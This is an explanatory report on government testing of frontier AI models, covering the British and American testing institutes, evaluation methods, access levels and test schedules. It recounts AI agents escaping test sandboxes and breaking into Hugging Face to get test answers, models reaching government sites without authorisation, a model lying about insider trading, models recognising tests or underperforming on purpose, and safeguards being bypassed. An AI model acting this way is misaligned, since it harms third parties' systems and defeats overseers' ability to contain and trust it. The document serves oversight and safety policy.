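# Government safety testing of frontier AI and proposals for an international testing framework

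## What government testing of frontier AI is and how it began

In government testing of frontier AI, specialists working for a state examine frontier models to find out whether they could do serious harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, at or near the highest capability of its time, that can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and operate a computer. The two oldest testing bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department that was called CAISI until 2026. Both date back to November 2023, when governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that companies should no longer be the only judges of their own models. Developers take part mostly by choice, and neither body has a regulator's powers.

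### How companies build a frontier model

To build a frontier model, a developer gathers examples from across the internet and removes duplicates and some harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, a neural network (a set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength) works through billions or trillions of these examples. When the network makes an error, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections. These strengths are called weights, and they store what the model learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts that governments initiated at the Bletchley summit, says that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are numbers in a file,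 so copying them costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then train it further, on selected examples or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and they alternate this post-training with tests until the model performs as they want. They save copies of the model during this process, called checkpoints, which a tester could examine separately. Next they add software that blocks harmful requests or answers, and "scaffolding" that gives the model tools, memory and the means to carry out a long plan. Scaffolding turns the model into an AI agent that can act on computer systems with little supervision. A tester therefore has to decide what to test, since the bare model and the finished product can behave quite differently. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that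 combines several models with web access and content filtering.

Developers often use a model internally for a while before releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know little about this internal deployment. Most developers release a model by letting customers use it over the internet while keeping the weights, so they can still add safeguards or withdraw it. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody can recall the model. Developers also keep updating their systems after release, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

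### What an evaluation can measure

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was first called, described its methods in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Automated question sets test a model broadly but in little depth, and help experts decide where to look more closely. In red-teaming, those experts interact with the model to probe its abilities and try to break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare what people can do with the model's help to what they can do with existing tools such as web search. In agent tests, researchers give the model tools and a goal and record how far it gets.

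Much of this effort goes into testing for dangerous capabilities, meaning knowledge or skill that would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. In one early exercise, AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. These scores don't measure how much a model would help an attacker. For a study of cyberattacks, the security firm Trail of Bits broke an attack into separate tasks and compared language models with experts on each one. It concluded that the models of 2023 might help a novice with a limited number of those tasks. The study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so this conclusion rests on the experts' judgement. Uplift studies include such a group.

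Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and testers measure their strength by attacking them. Before the Bletchley summit, AISI worked with the company Faculty AI and got past language models' safeguards immediately with basic prompting. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours and required fairly little skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that such attacks have since become harder, but users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

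Apollo Research, a private safety group, also tested whether a model would act outside its instructions. For the summit, it built a toy trading firm and put a language model in charge of the portfolio. The researchers told the model that insider trading is illegal, sent it messages suggesting that the firm was close to bankruptcy, and then gave it a tip about a coming merger. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and when a simulated manager asked whether it had inside information, it often gave a false answer. The test measured the model's tendency to behave this way, not its ability to do so. AISI presented the result as a single demonstration that should not be used to infer how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

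Evaluations are better at establishing that a danger exists than at ruling one out. When a model fails to produce a working attack, the testers may not have tried hard enough to get one. They therefore work on elicitation, which means using tools, prompts or further training to bring out a model's full ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. The report adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. AISI has never offered to certify a model as safe, and given these limits it probably could not.

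### Developers, private evaluators and the state

Developers are the first to test their models and know the most about them, because they have the weights, the training records and the people who built them. But everyone else has to take their word for the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, observed that companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the leading firms' internal evaluations. A company under commercial pressure to release a product also has a conflict of interest when it tests that product itself.

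Private third parties supply some of the missing independence. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of good practice published the week before the Bletchley summit, lists independent evaluators as a way to check developers' safety claims. Governments also rely on outside groups. By February 2024 AISI had about two dozen researchers of its own and 22 partner organisations, and groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research had done much of the early work on AI agents that it showed at the summit. But private groups need the developer's consent to access an unreleased model, as governments do under voluntary arrangements.

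The UK government's main argument for state testing in the founding paper was that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive information. For example, to judge whether a model's advice would really help someone make a chemical agent, a tester has to know which steps people usually fail at, and a state has good reason to keep a list of those steps classified. Intelligence agencies also know of cyberattack methods that private testers may not. An American executive order of June 2026 drew on this advantage. It directs three departments to set up a new benchmarking process for frontier models, working through bodies that include the National Security Agency, according to DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026). Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation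 and Security* (2026) adds that the process is classified and concerns advanced cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that developers may decline to take part.

This argument is strong for tests involving weapons and intrusion, but much weaker for tests of how agents behave, which private groups led without using secret information. It also supports involving security agencies more than it supports any particular civilian institute. The Commerce Department's centre, for example, leads only unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on methods and assessments.

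A government can also help in a way that requires no secret information. Competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what rival companies can tell one another, and the UK government proposed in the same paper that its institute could act as a trusted intermediary, hearing from all of them and passing on what others need to know. The paper also said that AISI would not regulate or take responsibility for any decision to release a model. The institute later described itself as a "secondary check".

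### The Bletchley agreement

The UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a general declaration on AI risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' report *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

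The participants agreed that frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, especially for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. Developers would remain responsible for safety testing. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also evaluated models developed in their countries. They planned to build public capacity for these evaluations, depending on their circumstances, and to share results with other countries where a model would be in use, provided they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Shared standards were to follow "in due course".

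In a press release, the UK government presented the plan as a move away from leaving companies to determine whether their own models were safe. That is a fair description of the ambition, but the text is a chair's summary in which governments "recognise", "plan" and "explore". It sets no deadline, does not require any company to hand over a model, and attaches no consequence to a bad result. It also gives the lead role to the country where the developer is based. Most of the companies on the list are American, with Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris, so most of the governments in the room were relying on others to run the tests and share the results.

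### Two institutes and their changes of name

Britain contributed AISI, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced on 26 October. On the day of the testing agreement, Donelan (2023), the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that an existing government taskforce would become the new, more permanent body. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute now has over 100 technical staff, but it is not backed by a frontier AI law. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons briefing, that Labour promised binding regulation of the most powerful models' developers in its 2024 manifesto, but the government has not introduced it.

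The American institute began the same week. The Biden administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Its tasks were to help develop testing standards, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers environments for evaluating new risks. The department also wanted it to align its work with institutes in allied countries, starting with Britain's.

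Both bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. On 14 February the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, closer ties with the defence laboratory and the national cyber security centre, and an end to any focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", but some of it did. The new remit left little room for studies like one AISI had reported a year earlier, in which a language model steered a teenager with affluent parents towards diplomacy 93% of the time and an otherwise similar teenager with less affluent parents only 13% of the time. The trade publication Computing, in *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, suggested that the institute would also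 drop "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. Kyle (2025) contradicted this in a letter ten days later, telling a committee chair that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed.

The American change, on 3 June 2025, was more openly political. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the move as a further sign that the Trump administration put innovation first, but noted that safety evaluations would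 continue. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its international role changed more. The 2023 institute had been told to align with allies, but the department now wanted the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help secure American dominance of international standards. Cooperation continued, and NIST lists a joint exercise with the UK institute among the centre's more recent work. But any proposal for common rules between states has to account for the American testing body's instructions to resist some of them.

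The centre was renamed again in 2026, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change came after the US government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, a label that some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Only the name seems to have changed, since NIST's current list of the centre's tasks repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

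### Testing earlier, and testing together

The Bletchley participants tied their tests to deployment. Yet a week before they met, British officials had written in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm, if someone stole or leaked it or if it did damage during internal use. This risk seemed rather theoretical in 2023, but much less so in the summer of 2026, when, as Rough recounts, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One proposal now before governments is therefore to test models in secure environments during training, as well as before release.

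The other proposal is a framework between governments that would replace the loose intentions of 2023 with common rules on who tests what and who learns the results. The President of Finland put this proposal on the diplomatic agenda in September 2026 by publishing an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

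## When to test, and why development itself can be dangerous

A model exists for some time before the public can use it, and it can do damage during that time. The argument for testing earlier has four premises:

1. Someone could steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards.
2. The developer's own staff could put the model to work inside the company, with access to important code and systems, before anyone has checked how it behaves.
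3. The model could act on other people's computers while its developer is training or testing it.
4. The model could speed up AI research so much that people can no longer oversee the work.

Each of these dangers can happen before release, so testing only at release comes too late. The disagreement is over how likely each danger is and whether earlier testing would reduce it. Developers have documented several cases of models acting on other people's computers, but the worries about theft and runaway research still rest mostly on reasoning.

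### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' true ability. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it used only for research. The agents got out of their isolated environment and onto the public internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their exercises, and broke in to get them. In a statement first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

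According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents executed code on 41 of the server processes behind Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents reached five customer datasets and that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions. The agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

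The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, eleven days after the agents got out and three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

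There had been earlier signs. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that it could not complete offline, and it tried and failed to get past the limits on its internet access. Within a week, agents in separate runs were leaving one another messages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team saw examples of both around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

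This is strong evidence that a model can act on real systems before its release, and it shows a gap in any rule tied to release. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage, so a mandatory pre-release test would not have applied to it. The signs in May came from training runs, so even a rule covering every formal evaluation would have applied too late.

OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI said it also tightened controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". Its longer-term plan covers containment, monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central process for responding to incidents. On 23 July, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that named the incident. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in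 Britain's House of Commons, wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### Government websites in Australia and the United States

The Australian case did less damage, but OpenAI took much longer to find it. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was doing a research task, not a hacking test. It was researching healthcare costs, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), and OpenAI was running training exercises to rate its models' performance, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*.

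OpenAI learned of the access in August and told Services Australia, the government agency concerned, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it publicly two weeks later and said the company had taken too long, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports.

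OpenAI and Albanese disagree about how serious the incident was. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, though investigators had not confirmed this at the time. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). But the portal was one of at least four Australian government sites involved, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), and the premier of New South Wales said an OpenAI bot had also accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau.

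Albanese's government said it was considering law-enforcement and legislative responses, and policy experts expect these could include requiring AI companies to report breaches by their products. In November the government published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warning organisations not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to contain agents during tests.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found similar cases when it searched its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some. In August the company found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)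 explains that an outside partner had built all four evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

To test whether Claude had taken offensive actions only because it thought the exercise was a simulation, Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. But Anthropic pointed out that the models never strayed from the exercise, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. The company thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

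A month later Anthropic reported some milder misbehaviour in ordinary tasks. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and getting round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and called the real-world impact minimal. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because the company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request.

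After this report, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). The summary adds that clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor the company has built, which blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

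Models have behaved this way at more than one developer and in more than one kind of task, and developers can take weeks or months to notice. We can't estimate how often it happens from these cases, because they are only the ones that companies found and chose to publish.

### Internal use, theft and faster research

There is less evidence on internal use, mainly because outsiders see little of it. Some of Anthropic's October cases came from the company's own use of Claude, which is direct evidence that the danger is real, though so far small. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. That may well have been right, but Anthropic was judging its own models, and those models are now old.

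Company rules also cover internal use less fully than release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, applies its risk assessments to models deployed externally, and to internal deployment only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that outside testing has the same gap. Third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, it notes, although the risk depends on how developers use and govern the models internally.

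Theft is a risk during development because a checkpoint is as easy to copy as a finished model, though the public evidence for this risk is slight. In OpenAI's incident, AI agents, not an outside thief, gained administrator-level control of a service inside its research network, but a skilled human attacker might do the same. Testing can't prevent theft, but it can show the developer how dangerous a checkpoint would be in the wrong hands, and therefore how much to spend on guarding it.

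The worry about faster research is the most speculative, but developers take it seriously. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that companies' safety policies use thresholds for dangerous abilities, including automated AI research and development as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) reports that people already use AI systems to accelerate AI research, and warns that some of the most useful techniques for monitoring those systems could degrade as AI develops. If both trends continue, developers will produce new models faster while understanding less about how they were made. This is still a forecast, and neither METR nor AISI describes a case in which research has already outpaced the people overseeing it.

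By October AISI had accepted the general point about timing. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The post followed the prime minister's commitment at the United Nations in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI's statement is significant because the institute has three years of experience in testing models. AISI wants to develop best practice with the companies, which could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to mandate anything. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and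 containment among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework. This raises a question of legal powers that AISI avoided.

### Objections to testing earlier

A low score on a test for dangerous abilities partway through training is weak evidence that the final model will be safe. Some abilities appear quite suddenly. Researchers have seen models' ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt emerge fully over a fivefold increase in training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Post-training and scaffolding then add further abilities.

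This is true, but besides helping to predict the final model, the test measures how dangerous the checkpoint is now, which matters because a thief could take it or a researcher could start using it the same week. A high score is also more informative than a low one. If a half-trained model can already plan a serious cyberattack, the finished one probably can too, and the developer has good reason to tighten security at once. Testers can narrow the gap between the checkpoint and the finished model by giving the checkpoint some quick post-training and tools before they examine it.

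However, the objection does identify a real limit of scheduled tests. In OpenAI's case, the useful early signs came from staff and monitoring tools that detected odd behaviour during training, not from a scheduled test. A government team visiting at fixed points might well have missed them. Scheduled tests therefore need continuous monitoring as well, and someone with the authority to act on an alert.

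A second complaint is the burden of testing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that frequent audits stay relevant for longer but create friction for development and safety teams. Frequent government tests would presumably do the same. Testers are also scarce, so AISI could not run a full set of expert tests on every checkpoint from every developer.

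Checkpoint tests could be done in two stages. Automated question sets can run on a copy of the model while training continues, and experts need to step in only if the scores jump or cross a warning threshold. Anthropic used a similar approach when it searched its 481 million transcripts. A first scan that took little compute picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, for a closer look by Claude. However, question sets are a poor measure of how an agent behaves over a long task.

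The most serious objection to testing is that it caused several of these incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, all four of Anthropic's intrusions happened during tests, and AISI had to report an incident of its own in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this incident was one of several across the sector. If testers switch off a model's safeguards and ask it to carry out attacks, running more tests should lead to more accidents.

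Part of the reply is that the containment failures behind these accidents are fixable. Anthropic's models, for example, had internet access by mistake. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only after completing a first phase of security improvements. OpenAI, by contrast, had restarted its own after two days.

Cancelling a test also doesn't remove the behaviour. OpenAI's agents had already probed their limits in training, and Claude took unintended actions in everyday tasks. Without tests, developers would have learned about these tendencies later, possibly from customers. Still, the objection is right that a government will increase the risk, at least for a while, if it schedules more tests of dangerous capabilities before it has a secure place to run them.

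### The possible test points

Before training there is no model to test, so reviewers can only examine the plan and how the previous model behaved. They can ask how much compute the run will use, what the model will be able to access while it trains, who can copy the weights, and what result would make the developer stop. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, proposes something similar for training already under way. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings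 complexity that is hard to foresee. A review of the plan might have caught the weak isolation in OpenAI's runs in May, or the task that could not be completed offline, but it could not have revealed an ability that nobody expected.

Tests at checkpoints are the first to involve an actual model. They can catch dangerous knowledge or hacking skill early enough for the developer to improve its security or change the rest of the run. They are much less useful for judging safeguards, which the developer has not built yet, or how the final product will behave. Government involvement at this stage would be new, although an earlier edition of METR's survey found that company policies typically provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

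A test before internal deployment can examine the model with the tools and permissions it will have inside the company. Testers can then find out whether an agent with access to the company's code stays within its instructions, and whether the monitoring would catch it if it did not. Such a test would also cover models like OpenAI's prototype that never approach release.

It is hard to say when internal deployment begins, because researchers can start using a checkpoint as soon as it is helpful. A workable rule would need a clear trigger, such as the first time a model can change the company's code without a person approving each step. A single test would not be enough, because staff keep finding new uses for a model and giving it new permissions. GovAI therefore recommends embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, work continuously, and publish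 detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models behave as their developer intends. GovAI notes that the chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments.

Testing before release is the most familiar kind, and it remains necessary. By then the safeguards are in place, so testers can attack them and see what an ordinary user or a determined criminal could get. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available, which is a sensible way to ration this work. For an open-weight model, the pre-release test is the last one that can prevent harm. But it comes when the developer has spent the money and wants to ship the product. It also does not reveal harm the model may already have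 done.

After release, testers can learn from real use. Users invent new tools and new ways around safeguards, and each update needs a new test. Developers can also search their records for incidents they missed, as Anthropic did. A developer that still controls the model can act on these findings, but if the weights are open, testers can only warn people about what is already in circulation.

### A worked schedule

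Training compute is a simple guide to how often to test during a run, because a model's abilities tend to grow with it. The rule is to test at every fourfold increase in compute. Suppose a developer's last model used 1 unit of compute and has been fully tested, and the new run will end at 10 units. Testers examine a checkpoint at 4 units. The next fourfold increase would come at 16 units, after the run has ended, so the only other test is on the fully trained model at 10.

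More generally, if a run ends at *R* times its predecessor's compute and the rule requires a test at every *k*-fold rise, the number of tests, including the final one, is log *R* ÷ log *k*, rounded up. With *R* = 10 and *k* = 4, this gives 1.66, or 2 tests. Testing at every doubling, as OpenAI's first draft of its safety framework required in 2023, would mean four tests for the same run, at 2, 4, 8 and 10 units. The right interval depends on how quickly a dangerous ability can appear. With a fourfold interval, a new skill could emerge between 4 and 10 units, when the run is unchecked.

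The time a test takes also matters. If the run takes 100 days at a steady pace, it reaches 4 units on day 40. A two-week test started then produces its result on day 54, when the run will have used 5.4 units if it has continued. The developer can either pause the run and leave very expensive chips idle, or continue and accept that the result describes an older, weaker model. This is another reason to make the midway test quick and mostly automatic.

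Better training methods can increase the number of tests required. If they double what each unit of compute achieves, ten units count as twenty "effective" units. The fourfold rule then requires tests at 4, 16 and 20 effective units, so there are two midway tests instead of one. Applying the rule therefore means estimating the improvement, and the developer knows far more about it than the government does.

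Compute is also a poor measure of progress in post-training, where a developer can add a good deal of ability with relatively little extra computation. A sensible schedule would therefore include some triggers unrelated to compute: the start of reinforcement learning, the first internal use, a sudden jump in automated scores, and perhaps a maximum of three months between tests. An agent's attempt to get past its limits should also trigger a test. This rule would have required OpenAI to stop and test by late May, when its staff saw agents using the internet without permission, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

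## Getting access to the models

Every test in such a schedule depends on what the developer lets the testers see and do. They may only be able to type questions into the model, as a customer would, or they may work inside the company with the weights, the training records and the people who built the model. More access usually makes the results more reliable, but it also gives outsiders more of the company's secrets and more access to the model's dangerous abilities. In Britain and the United States, government testers mostly get access by asking developers for it.

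### What each kind of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations, or the right to train it further. White-box access covers the whole model.

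With ordinary queries, testers can see what a user would get, including whether the model answers dangerous questions and whether simple tricks get past its refusals. The developer exposes little beyond what it already planned to sell. But testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model knows the answer, and caps on the number of queries can leave them with too few results for sound statistics. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

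To measure what a model can do, testers need a version with reduced safeguards. The developer can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" model that it has not trained to refuse. Suppose the ordinary model completes none of 20 tasks in a biology test and the helpful-only version completes 12. In that case, only the safeguards keep a user from getting capable help, so the testers should spend their time attacking them. If neither version completes any tasks, the safeguards matter much less. This kind of access is dangerous because a malicious tester, or someone with a tester's stolen password, could use the unguarded version for a real attack.

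Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who have the raw text of this "chain of thought" can distinguish a model that tried and failed from one that deliberately underperformed. They may also find places where the model writes that it is probably being tested. It is even more useful to read the reasoning at several checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), because testers can then see how it changes. According to research that GovAI cites, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Companies have a commercial reason to guard the raw text, because a rival could use it to train its own model. The text may also become less useful to testers, because models could learn to control what they write or start to reason in a form that people can't read.

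Grey-box access can include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model produces a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.90), yet if a million users asked the same question, about 100 of them would get the answer. A tester with access to the probabilities can multiply them for each successive word to calculate how likely the answer is, without having to produce it. This works only for a wording that the tester has thought of. Sharing the probabilities risks exposing the company's design, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

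Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model can find out what someone with a little expertise could get it to do. Training on a modest set of examples may reveal a skill that prompts don't. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune, and for models that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service. The testers' examples and methods are also dangerous, because a thief could use them to remove the safeguards from another copy of the model.

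With white-box access, testers can watch and alter the model's internal state. They can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or push the model towards a forbidden behaviour directly instead of searching for a prompt that triggers it. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that testers had missed when they saw only inputs and outputs. These methods may also be the best check on a model that recognises tests, because the tester doesn't have to trust its answers. A leak of the weights would be the worst outcome of any test, but testers don't need their own copy. The developer can run their methods on its own servers, or invite them to work on site in a secure test environment.

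Even with the weights, testers learn little about how the developer runs the model. For that, they need internal records and staff who can explain them. The records may cover the training data, the product's tools and instructions, the company's own test results and the performance of its filters. Companies can share a lot or very little. In one case OpenAI assured METR only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With full transcripts of OpenAI's tests, METR could have judged the quality of those tests. But transcripts can contain details about pathogens or weak points in the safeguards, and a court may order a company to produce documents that it has shared with an outsider. A court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

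Charnock and colleagues suggest three packages of model access and information. A minor update might need only black-box access and basic information, while a large jump in ability would call for grey-box access and fuller records. They would reserve white-box access and comprehensive records for a step change in ability, or for a release decision that depends on the result. This is a reasonable default, but the access testers need also depends on what they want to find out. For instance, testers checking whether a company's monitoring catches rogue agents need its logs and staff much more than its model weights.

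### The American agreements

The US government obtains access through agreements with individual companies. In August 2024, its AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind. The institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding.

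On 5 May 2026 the same body, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the department had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI action plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson had confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda.

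These agreements give CAISI more than ordinary query access. Developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and a task force of government national security specialists gives regular feedback. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many of the tests took place before release, how long they lasted, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

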